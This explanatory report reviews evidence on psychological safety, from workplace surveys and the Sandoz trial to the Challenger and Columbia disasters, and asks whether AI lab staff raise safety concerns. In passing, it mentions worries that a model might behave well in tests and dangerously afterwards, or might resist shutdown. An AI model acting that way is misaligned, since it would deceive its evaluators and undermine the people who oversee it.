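Most research on psychological safety relies on surveys in which employees describe their team and then rate its results or their own behavior. These surveys show that safety and good results tend to go together, but there are several possible explanations besides safety improving results. Only a few researchers have tried to raise psychological safety and observed the effects. Some researchers also argue that a team can have too much psychological safety.

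### What a survey correlation can hide

A one-time survey, like Edmondson's 1999 study, cannot show what caused what. At the drug company Sandoz, teams whose managers were more senior felt slightly safer. Fernández Castro (2025) points out in *Managing Culture* that managers may learn to make people feel safe as they gain experience, or that companies may promote the managers who already do. Sherf and colleagues surveyed the same people repeatedly, which helps, but one-time surveys remain common. Hata, Nitta and colleagues (2026) used one at a Japanese university hospital for *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*.

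Having the same person rate both cause and effect, as in the software studies, creates what researchers call common-method bias. Suppose employees fill in one scale on psychological safety and another on speaking up, and a researcher standardizes both so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Mood has a loading of 0.5 on each scale, which means that someone whose mood is one standard deviation above average scores 0.5 higher on both. If nothing else connects the scales, their correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the parts of the scores that mood does not affect have a correlation of r, the researcher will see

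0.25 + 0.75 × r

In the meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, psychological safety had a correlation of 0.31 with speaking up and 0.62 with learning behavior. If mood had a correlation of 0.5 with each of these three measures, controlling for it would reduce those figures to 0.08 and 0.49. Mood would then account for most of the association with speaking up but much less of the association with learning.

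The assumed loading of 0.5 is realistic. For individuals, the correlation between safety and good relations with the leader was 0.16 lower when different people rated the two, which is the drop that mood loadings of 0.4 would produce. For groups, it was 0.29 lower, which implies loadings of about 0.54. These comparisons may exaggerate the bias, because two people who rate the same relationship also know different things about it.

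The Sandoz data show a similar pattern. The table gives correlations with team psychological safety before the company tried to change it.

| Compared with team psychological safety | Source of the data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the manager | Same survey | 0.90 |
| Encouragement to experiment | Same survey | 0.86 |
| Support from the manager | Same survey | 0.83 |
| Freedom to speak one's mind in the company | Separate survey | 0.59 |
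| Staff moving to another team at the same level | Personnel records | −0.14 |

Part of the decline must be real, because people change teams for many reasons besides feeling unsafe. But the answers about safety and the answers about the manager correlate at 0.90, so the two sets of questions measure nearly the same thing. An employee who likes her manager may have given high marks on both.

Researchers also use "psychological safety" to mean different things. At Sandoz, "team" safety meant feeling safe sharing feedback and thinking that the team values different perspectives, while "organizational" safety meant feeling free to speak one's mind without negative consequences. Some studies of schools and hospitals measure safety across a whole workplace, where people may hardly know each other. Outside research, managers often take the term to mean being nice. A benefit or harm found under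 one meaning may not hold under the others.

### Does psychological safety protect patients?

Survey bias would matter less if psychologically safer teams also had better results on measures that do not depend on opinion. For *Psychological safety and patient safety* (2025), Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues searched for health care studies with such measures and found only nine. Five reported a significant association, but the outcomes differed too much for the reviewers to combine.

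Some results are hard to interpret. In psychiatric units with lower psychological safety, staff physically restrained patients more often, while in units with higher psychological safety they more often shut patients in a room alone. Two other studies found fewer reported errors where staff felt safer. Both counts depend on staff reporting errors, the problem Edmondson ran into in 1996. The remaining studies found no significant association between psychological safety and infections, following a checklist for inserting a catheter into a large vein, or giving medication on time.

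One of the nine studies gave radiation oncology staff five scenarios in which a patient with a pacemaker came progressively closer to harm. Psychological safety predicted willingness to report the near misses, and the link was stronger the closer the patient came to harm. Psychological safety may therefore encourage early warnings less than obvious ones. Montgomery and colleagues also describe another radiation oncology study, in which physicians felt safest but staff in other professions were more likely to use the reporting system. Like the South Korean nurses described earlier, these staff may have found reporting easier than objecting in person.

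Montgomery and colleagues drew no clear conclusion about whether psychological safety protects patients. Eight of the nine studies they reviewed came from the United States, 88% of the participants were nurses, and they rated only one study as good quality. With so little evidence, a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. But *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting* (Grailey, Murray and colleagues, 2021) begins by stating that psychological safety improves error prevention, and the evidence does not justify that confidence.

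### Attempts to raise psychological safety

An experiment can avoid reverse causation. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, describe what they believe is the first randomized trial aimed at raising psychological safety in a real organization. It took place in the fall of 2021 at Sandoz, then the generic-drugs division of Novartis. Fernández Castro's dissertation includes a later version of the analysis.

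The researchers randomly assigned 684 teams to three groups. In two of them, managers received emails from the company's leadership urging them to use regular one-to-one meetings to build psychological safety, along with a one-page guide for their group. Managers in the "needs" group were to ask what mattered most to each employee in the long run, such as career hopes or work-life balance. Those in the "tasks" group were to find and remove obstacles to each employee's work. Managers in the control group learned only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

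After six weeks, the researchers compared the groups using the company's regular surveys. They had before-and-after results for 544 teams with 4,349 employees. The table shows the differences from the control group on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Needs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team psychological safety | +1.7* | +0.8 |
| Encouragement to experiment | +1.8* | +0.8 |
| Encouragement to take informed risks | +1.1 | +0.8 |
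| Freedom to speak one's mind in the company | +0.1 | −1.2 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The emails cost almost nothing and had a small effect, a rise of 1.7 points (95% confidence interval about 0.2 to 3.2), or 14% of the standard deviation between teams. A ten-person team's average would rise by that much if one member raised her rating by 17 points and nobody else changed theirs. The gap between the needs and tasks groups could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not show that talking about needs works better than talking about tasks.

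Teams that started in the lowest third for psychological safety gained 4.9 points when their managers received the needs guide. Those in the top third already averaged about 95 and had almost no room to improve. This suggests that a company should concentrate on the teams with the lowest scores. However, the researchers also split the teams in many other ways, and they treat these results as exploratory.

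Responses to the statement closest to voice, about speaking one's mind without fear of negative consequences, barely changed. That statement was about the whole company, and Detert and Trevino found that leaders above the immediate manager also affect voice. The researchers did not measure whether anyone raised more concerns. Even if the entire correlation of 0.31 between safety and voice were causal, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in safety would increase voice by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

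Employees in the needs group had just received extra attention from their managers, and they also rated those managers more highly. Calendar records for 144 teams show about 0.4 more meetings per employee per month in this group, above the usual 1.4. Because the survey came soon afterwards, it may have measured some gratitude as well as greater safety. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted, because Sandoz began sharing the findings with all its staff in January 2022.

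Hospitals have tried more intensive methods. For *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) planned to review attempts to improve psychological safety, but found so few that they added programs aimed at speaking up. The 14 they included were all in health care, and the results were mixed. For example, two research teams taught anesthesiologists ways to speak up and then tested them in simulated operations. One team found an improvement, and the other found no significant change.

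Only three of the 14 studies assessed psychological safety itself, and two of them reported improvement. The third followed two new project teams led by the same supportive facilitator, and safety developed fully in only one. That team had stable membership and worked where people were used to making decisions together. A good facilitator may therefore achieve little in a team whose members keep changing or whose organization leaves decisions to the boss.

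Research on safety training in general gives an idea of how much any course is likely to achieve. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) combined 157 studies from many industries, including courses on technical skills and on skills such as teamwork. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. The last column shows where the average trained person would rank among 100 untrained people if scores followed a normal distribution.

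| Outcome | Effect | Rank among 100 untrained people |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 1.18 | 88th |
| Reactions to the course | 0.92 | 82nd |
| Use of the training at work | 0.61 | 73rd |
| Indicators of safety | 0.26 | 60th |

The effect of training shrinks as the outcome gets further from the classroom. A trainee may learn how to challenge a superior but never need to, or may do so and be ignored. Effects also seemed weaker when the training was meant to protect others, such as patients or customers, rather than the employees themselves. *The Effects of Industry Risk Level on Safety Training Outcomes* (2022), a meta-analysis of 90 reports, also found a larger effect on safety knowledge (0.87) than on safety participation (0.25), meaning voluntary efforts to improve safety. A company that evaluates a speak-up course with a quiz on the last day will therefore probably overestimate what the course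 has achieved.

### Can a team feel too safe?

The best-known argument for harm concerns routine work. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) propose in *The limits of psychological safety* that moderate safety improves performance but very high safety reduces it, because people pay less attention to routine tasks. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Peter Cappelli gives the example of a nurse, who should follow the standard protocol for giving medicine rather than try something new. He also suggests that people may feel very safe only when they expect no serious consequences for poor work.

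Eldor and colleagues tested the idea in five studies:

| Sample | Measure of performance |
|---|---|
| 474 employees at 11 knowledge-based companies | Supervisors' ratings |
| 301 nurses at one hospital | Appraisal ratings |
| 365 employees in biomedical start-ups | Supervisors' ratings |
| 82 work units | Supervisors' ratings |
| A retail chain, over 800 store-years | Secret shoppers' ratings of service, and revenue per hour |

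These measures avoid common-method bias, because the employees who rated safety did not rate performance. The weak point is the evidence for a decline at the top. A simple way to look for one is to fit the curve

performance = a + b × safety + c × safety²

If b is positive and c is negative, performance rises with safety until safety equals −b ÷ (2c), then falls. With b = 0.8 and c = −0.1, the peak is at 4. If both are positive, higher safety always goes with better performance.

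Psych Safety's critique, also titled *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, reports that c was positive for six of the seven outcomes, whereas the theory requires a negative c. Eldor and colleagues relied mainly on a more flexible method that estimates the slope at each level of safety. In the three studies that report where the slope turned negative, it did so at or above the 97th percentile. About 14 people in a sample of 474 score that high, and the paper reports no test of whether the downturn could be due to chance. Eldor and colleagues also assumed that the work was routine without measuring it, and none of their studies measured the distraction that supposedly causes the harm.

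Psych Safety sells training in psychological safety, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But its objections are specific enough to check against the paper, and it does not claim to have ruled out a decline. It considers the retail study the strongest of the five. In stores where employees felt little collective accountability, higher psychological safety was associated with worse service and lower revenue per hour. The study covers only one chain, but it is a reason to worry about comfortable workplaces where nobody is held accountable for results.

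None of this research measured whether people warned of danger. A nurse can follow the medication protocol exactly and still warn a colleague who has picked up the wrong bag. Even if very high psychological safety did make routine work slightly worse, a hospital might accept that in exchange for more warnings.

Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis found a different kind of harm in *Thick as Thieves* (2011), a study of 126 student teams. Teams whose members judged actions by their results rather than by fixed rules were more likely to behave unethically, and this tendency was stronger where psychological safety was high. A likely reason is that someone has to suggest cheating first, which is an interpersonal risk because the rest of the team may be shocked. Psychological safety makes it easier to propose cheating as well as to object to it, so its effect depends on what members want to say.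 Students have less to lose from cheating than most professionals, so the size of the effect may not carry over to workplaces.

### Safety and accountability

Edmondson offers a possible answer to such findings in *Psychological Safety Does Not Equal "Anything Goes"*. She treats safety and standards as separate dimensions and argues that teams do best when both are high. According to Psych Safety's *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*, Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey made a similar case in a 2025 Harvard Business Review article and disclosed paid consulting for companies it discusses.

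Part of the disagreement is about what the term means. Cappelli asks whether anyone could feel psychologically safe after a bad but deserved appraisal. They could by Edmondson's definition, if they still expected a fair hearing the next time they admitted a mistake. But if defenders of the idea say that every safe team with poor results must have been merely comfortable, no evidence could count against it. The claim is testable only if researchers measure safety and accountability separately and check which combination does best.

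*When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* (Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues, 2022) examined psychological safety and accountability in 545 New York City public schools, using over 170,000 survey responses from teachers across three years. Accountability meant how far teachers felt answerable for their work. Schools did best over time where accountability was relatively high and safety relatively low, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that without accountability, people in a comfortable workplace may use their freedom to make complaints that do not improve the work.

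This result contradicts the prediction that high safety and high accountability work best together, but the test was not ideal. Psych Safety's *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?* notes that the "low" schools still averaged 2.6 on a four-point scale, so the study did not test workplaces ruled by fear. It measured performance by whether a school met a federal target based largely on test scores. Teachers also work mostly alone in their classrooms, whereas psychological safety should matter most when people depend on each other.

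Eldor and colleagues expected accountability to prevent the harm from high psychological safety, but by Psych Safety's count, the predicted pattern was statistically significant for only one of the four outcomes they tested.

Edmondson has better evidence for a related claim, that psychological safety works better alongside joint problem-solving. *Speaking Up and Taking Action* (Bahadurzada, Kerrissey and Edmondson, 2024) used repeated surveys of 14,943 health care workers. Psychological safety was associated with more improvement in safety, and the association was stronger where staff treated problems as shared and solved them together. But joint problem-solving doesn't require accountability, since a team can work on problems together without anyone having to answer for the result. The study therefore supports the view that psychological safety needs something alongside it, but doesn't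 show that high standards are what it needs.

### Grading the main claims

The grades below are based on the evidence available now. A claim graded "unsupported" has no good evidence yet, but may still be true.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that feel safer also report more learning | Well supported | Many studies agree, and the correlation is too large for mood alone to explain easily |
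| Safety training improves knowledge more than it improves safety | Well supported | Two meta-analyses found the same pattern |
| Managers can make their teams feel safer | Plausible | One large randomized trial found a small effect after six weeks |
| Making a team feel safer leads to more warnings | Plausible | Surveys and simulations point this way, but the Sandoz trial did not count warnings |
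| Safety makes cheating more likely in some teams | Plausible | One study of student teams found this |
| Safety reduces harm to patients | Unsupported | Nine studies with objective measures gave mixed results |
| Very high safety worsens routine work | Unsupported | The reported decline rests on very few people |
| Safety works best combined with high accountability | Unsupported | The schools study found a different combination did best |

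## Why is a speculative risk harder to raise than a concrete error?

Most research on speaking up is about errors a colleague can confirm, such as giving a patient the wrong drug. An AI researcher may instead have a speculative concern, a worry about harm that has not occurred and that nobody can yet demonstrate. For example, she may suspect that a future model will behave well in tests but dangerously afterwards. The table compares this worry with two concrete errors, including one in an evaluation (a test of what a model can do or how it behaves).

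| | Wrong drug dose | Bug in an evaluation | Worry about a future model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | The prescription and the usual dose range | What the test is supposed to measure | None that all colleagues accept |
| Visible evidence | The label on the bag | Code that anyone can run again | Arguments, and hints from today's models |
| Speed of feedback | Minutes to days | Hours to days | Months or years, if ever |
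| Who must prove what | The person giving the drug must be able to show that it is right | The critic shows the bug, and then the author must fix it | Often, the critic must show that the danger is real |

A nurse who questions a dose can check the label with a colleague, and if she was wrong, they soon forget it. Clinicians still often doubt their own judgment. An AI researcher who raises a speculative risk has more reason for doubt, because her colleagues can accept everything she has observed and still reject her conclusion. If the lab adds safeguards and nothing bad happens, nobody can easily tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger never existed.

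### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. Each booster consisted of segments stacked end to end, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to hold in the hot gas. The engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal in time. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit, and the rings had never been colder than 53 degrees on an earlier launch. Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees.

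The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, took testimony about the conference call that followed. When someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base." He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly the rubber sprang back when cold. Another participant pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that the leak at 53 degrees was much worse and had left jet-black grease around almost a third of one joint.

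The flight records contained better evidence than the engineers presented. The Rogers Commission later compared all the earlier flights, including those without damage. Rings were damaged on all four launches at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The discussion that night focused on damaged flights, which hid the pattern. Even with the full record, however, the engineers could not have known what would happen at 26 degrees.

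George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the recommendation appalled him, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued again, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then agreed to the launch. Challenger broke apart just over a minute into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

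Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He noticed the reversal only days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, observed that a proof of seal failure would have been wrong, because five of the seals held.

Suppose everyone agrees that a launch has a 10% chance of disaster. The launch stops if the rule is to launch only when the risk is below 1%, but goes ahead if the rule is to stop only when disaster is more likely than not. The choice of rule decides the outcome for every risk between 1% and 50%, so better evidence that the risk is 10% would not change the decision. An engineer with a speculative concern therefore needs to know which rule applies before she argues about the data.

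The managers' confidence had also developed over several years. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA's engineers came to accept ring damage. A damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, which suggested that they had solved the problem. Some damage arose in such unusual circumstances that they didn't expect it again, and other damage became so common that it seemed normal. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. On her account, it didn't require anyone to hide anything or break rules, because each safe landing made the next launch look reasonable, and by January 1986 anyone who objected had to argue against a record of 24 successful flights.

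### Columbia and ambiguous threats

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, all of which had landed safely.

*Facing ambiguous threats* (Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2006) uses Columbia as its main example of an ambiguous threat, a sign that may or may not point to a future catastrophe. Such signs are easy to play down. A speaker at a workshop described in Harvard Medical School's *Ambiguous Threats* noted that "foam" is not a frightening word and that "shuttle" suggests routine transport.

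According to the accident investigators' account, published by Spaceflight Now, engineers used a computer model to estimate how deeply the foam had penetrated the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. The model predicted a depth greater than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this result, partly because the model usually overestimated damage. But it had been calibrated on small pieces of debris, and the investigators estimated that this piece was 400 times larger. Although the engineers had reason to doubt the prediction, they had no test data to support a more reassuring one, and they never fully explained this uncertainty to the mission's managers.

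Engineers and technical managers asked three times for photographs of the wing in orbit, but senior managers declined to obtain them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, said there was not much anyone could do about damage, so it was not really a factor during the flight. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing its crew of seven. NASA later concluded that another shuttle might have rescued the crew if managers had confirmed the damage within the first week of the flight.

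The Thiokol engineers had asked NASA to postpone a launch, while the Columbia engineers wanted only a photograph to show that the danger was real. But managers wanted a reason to believe in the danger before they would request the photograph. An AI researcher is in the same position if she needs computing time to investigate a worry but has to justify the request with results she doesn't yet have.

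A talk on HSTalks says that one of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, stayed silent at a meeting of about 35 people eight days into the mission, and presents his silence as a failure of psychological safety. Another plausible explanation is that he thought speaking up would be futile, because managers had already turned down his emailed requests for pictures.

Some people may never form a concern to raise. Park, Tangirala and colleagues (2024), in *Unnoticed problems and overlooked opportunities*, argue that employees who face an ambiguous threat often fail to notice weaknesses in their organization's work, and so have nothing to report. Field surveys and preregistered experiments supported this. The effect was stronger among employees who trusted their manager to be capable and to care about the unit. A trusted manager may therefore make it easier to speak up but also lead people to assume that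 she is handling the threat.

Fear of raising a false alarm can also keep people quiet. Georgia Tech's *Hyunsun Park's Research Discovers That a Preoccupation With Failure Empowers Employee Voice* (2025) quotes an interviewee who noticed odd readings, was not sure they were serious and said nothing. Training people to be more vigilant would not have been enough here, because this person had already noticed the problem.

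### Ten warnings with a 2% chance each

Suppose an engineer raises ten independent concerns, each with a 2% chance of being right. Checking a concern takes 1 unit of work, and a real problem that nobody catches does harm equivalent to 100 units of work. If a check always catches a real problem, it prevents harm equivalent to 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of work on average. That is twice the work the check takes, so she is right to raise all ten.

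The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. She would need to raise 35 such concerns to have a better than even chance of being right at least once.

Her colleagues should hold very little against her for being wrong ten times in a row. Suppose they start out thinking she is equally likely to be a good judge, whose concerns are right 2% of the time, or an alarmist, whose concerns are right 0.1% of the time. A good judge has an 82% chance of being wrong ten times in a row, and an alarmist has a 99% chance. The chance that she is a good judge therefore falls from 50% to 45% (0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.99)).

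Real colleagues may be much harsher. They are used to bug reports, where a competent engineer is usually right, and by that standard ten misses in a row look terrible. If she expects this, she may keep the eleventh concern to herself, although it is worth as much as the first.

Managers have the opposite problem when they receive too many warnings. Park recommends that organizations train employees to mention possible problems even when they are unsure. Suppose a lab does this and receives 100 concerns. Ten have a 2% chance of being right and 90 have a 0.1% chance, but nobody can tell which are which without looking into them.

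| What the lab does | Cost | Harm prevented on average | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all 100 fully | 100 | 29 | −71 |
| Ignores all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks briefly at each (0.05 units), then fully checks the best ten | 15 | 20 | +5 |

With these numbers, ignoring everyone is better than checking everything, so an overloaded manager who stops listening may not be foolish. The brief look makes listening worthwhile if it identifies the serious concerns fairly reliably.

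Some hospitals use a similar method. A nurse who sees any of a list of early warning signs of cardiac arrest calls a small team, which quickly decides whether the patient needs a specialist. Roberto and colleagues, who describe the method, report that cardiac arrests fell dramatically at some hospitals. However, the MERIT study (2005), a randomized trial in 23 Australian hospitals, found no significant reduction in a combined count of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care, even though staff at hospitals with such a team called for help much more often. Making it easier to raise an alarm can therefore produce many more alarms without a measurable benefit.

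The calculation also depends on the size of the harm. If an undetected problem did 100,000 units of harm, even a concern with a 0.1% chance of being right would deserve a full check. But by this reasoning, anyone could justify almost any check by imagining a large enough disaster. To agree on which warnings are reasonable, colleagues need roughly similar views of both the probability and the harm.

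### AI researchers disagree about the risks

AI researchers worry about different things. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 of them in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values and under control, and 3.4% named existential risk, such as human extinction.

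The survey asked only for researchers' greatest worry, so the 97% who named something else did not necessarily dismiss existential risk. But the figures do show that a researcher who worries mainly about losing control of AI will have few colleagues with the same priority. About half of researchers (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey did not define, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%).

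*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of 111 AI experts that examined the reasons for such differences. It found two clusters of beliefs. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
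|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

77% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Many experts apparently think that catastrophic risk deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it. A colleague can support safety research in general and still dismiss a particular warning.

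Neither survey describes frontier labs well. Most respondents worked in universities, only roughly one in ten people invited took part, and Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers. Both surveys also predate much of the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed many minds.

Still, disagreements this deep would make a warning hard to discuss. A programmer and a reviewer both accept that a failed test means something is wrong. But if a safety researcher warns that a model may resist shutdown, an engineer who thinks people can always turn it off may see nothing to investigate. The two may also lack a common vocabulary. In Field's survey, 63% of experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts knew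 the least about such ideas, but this does not show that explaining them would change anyone's mind, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

### Setting thresholds in advance

People who disagree about a danger may be able to agree in advance on what would count as a warning sign. Written rules affected which concerns were passed up the night before the Challenger launch. After the conference call, Mulloy phoned his superior Arnold Aldrich about rough weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, because the launch criteria required them to discuss it. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings. He told the Rogers Commission that the O-ring issue violated no launch criterion and that people at his own level had resolved it. A temperature limit for the joints, set months earlier, would have required someone to justify an exception.

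A threshold does little if people can waive it unnoticed. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

A threshold can also cover harm that has not yet appeared. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. The company can treat that threshold as met if it observes the speed-up or only expects it from future models. Under such a rule, an employee who warns about the next model does not first have to show that the current one is dangerous.

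If a threshold is based on expectations, someone still has to decide whose expectations count. Colleagues who see AI as a controllable tool may expect no danger from the next model, and so deny that the company has reached the threshold.

### Forecasts, premortems and recorded dissent

Written forecasts would let colleagues judge a warning by the probability its author gave. An engineer who writes "2%" has not made a mistake if nothing happens. Ten such forecasts are too few to test her judgment, but a team can pool its records. If 20 people each record ten independent concerns at 2%, about four of the 200 should come true, and the chance that none will is under 2%. If none did, that would be good evidence that the team overestimates these risks.

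Researchers have tested forecasting, but not as a way to encourage people to raise warnings. In forecasting tournaments run by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, a short course in probability made people's forecasts more accurate. Most of the tournament questions could be answered within about a year. A worry about a model several generations away would take longer to check, so the person raising it would need to name earlier signs, such as a model behaving differently when it can tell it is being tested.

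In a premortem, a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has already failed. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, and then they read them out. Naming a danger this way should seem less disloyal than raising an objection, because the leader asked members to do it. They also don't have to show that the failure will happen during the exercise, since everyone is already assuming it has.

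The evidence for premortems is encouraging but indirect. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people gave more reasons for an event, though not necessarily better ones, when they imagined that it had certainly happened. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticizing it did. Neither study shows that teams that hold premortems have fewer failures. A premortem also produces a list of dangers without probabilities, so a team that stops there may only add to the concerns it already has.

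Recorded dissent addresses a different weakness, the tendency for objections to disappear as a decision moves up the hierarchy. When Thiokol's managers returned to the call and approved the Challenger launch, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning, the director of the NASA center responsible for the boosters heard that everyone had agreed. In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell says he still regrets not telling NASA, "There's a dissenting view here." If the launch approval form had included a space for objections, Russell would not have had to interrupt his executives to state one.

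NASA later changed its process so that contractors' objections would reach the people who control a launch. That change did not help the Columbia engineers, because their concern arose after launch and they needed a manager to request photographs. According to Vaughan, the Columbia investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority could investigate a recorded objection without the project's permission. The recommendation comes from the study of two accidents, and nobody has compared organizations that have such an authority with similar ones that lack it.

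## Do staff at AI labs voice their safety concerns?

Some staff at AI labs voice safety concerns, and in July 2026 more than a thousand signed a public letter about the speed of AI development. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how many keep their concerns to themselves. The surveys, interviews, whistleblower cases, letters and press reports come mostly from people who chose to talk, so they are better evidence of what worries lab staff than of how often staff stay silent.

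### Surveys

In October 2026, the marketing firm Movchan Agency published a poll of AI workers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Fear of an industry blacklist was cited by 42%, and fear of losing equity by 40%.

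The poll is weak evidence about frontier labs. "AI workers" could include anyone from an Anthropic researcher to a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shopping site. Unless the firm shows how many people it asked and how it found them, nobody can tell whom the 82% represents. The question also covered capability and accuracy, although the headlines mention only safety, so keeping quiet about a chatbot's wrong answers would count the same as keeping quiet about a dangerous model.

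The figure would be hard to interpret even with a perfect sample, because it counts everyone who has ever stayed quiet. An employee who holds back a concern in one of every hundred meetings has an 82% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁷¹) of having done so at least once in 171 meetings. The share who have ever stayed quiet is also close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found in other industries more than 20 years ago, so it gives no reason to think that AI companies are worse than other employers.

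The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, is running a more careful survey, designed with Coventry University. The anonymous questionnaire is for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and covers what concerns they might raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

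To keep outsiders from answering, AIWI recruits through channels where it can partly check who people are, and asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but will make it hard to tell whether a problem exists at all six labs or only one. AIWI also promises on the survey page that it collects no metadata, but says elsewhere on the page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This contradiction could deter cautious employees from answering.

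These checks can confirm that respondents work at a lab, but not that they are typical of its staff. If 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees have withheld a concern, the survey could give a figure far above or below 20%, depending on who answers.

| Who is keener to answer | Answers from the 200 who withheld a concern | Answers from the other 800 | Share of respondents who withheld one |
|---|---|---|---|
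| People with a concern | 20 (10%) | 16 (2%) | 56% |
| People without one | 2 (1%) | 40 (5%) | 5% |

The second row is plausible because people who are afraid to speak to their manager may also be afraid to answer a questionnaire. AIWI could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how many people it invited through each channel and how many answered.

### Interviews

Confidential interviews can show why people stay silent, though not how many do. An early example is a 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from a company called Gladstone AI. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, writes that Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee described a "lax approach to safety" that came from not wanting to slow the lab's work. Another worried that their lab could not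 contain the highly capable system it expected to build soon.

According to Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, many of those who shared concerns expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. This motive differs from fear for one's career. A safety researcher who cares only about preventing a disaster may reasonably keep quiet in public about a modest problem so that she can still influence decisions about a worse one. The risk is that she keeps finding reasons to wait. Her reasoning applies less to raising concerns internally, unless managers exclude people who disagree with them.

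Harris called Gladstone a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their labs would avoid catastrophe, so worried researchers were probably overrepresented. Some of the 200 experts did not work at labs. The report is useful evidence that such concerns existed in early 2024, but labs have changed a lot since then.

In 2025, AIWI described its conversations with current and former lab employees, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected that using it would bring subtle, indirect consequences but not dismissal, a fear that also came up in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues.

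Some of this distrust may be justified. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. But AIWI campaigns for stronger protections, and employees with a bad experience have more reason to contact it than those whose manager fixed the problem. Its conversations therefore show that distrust exists at these labs, but they can't show how widespread it is.

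### Whistleblower cases

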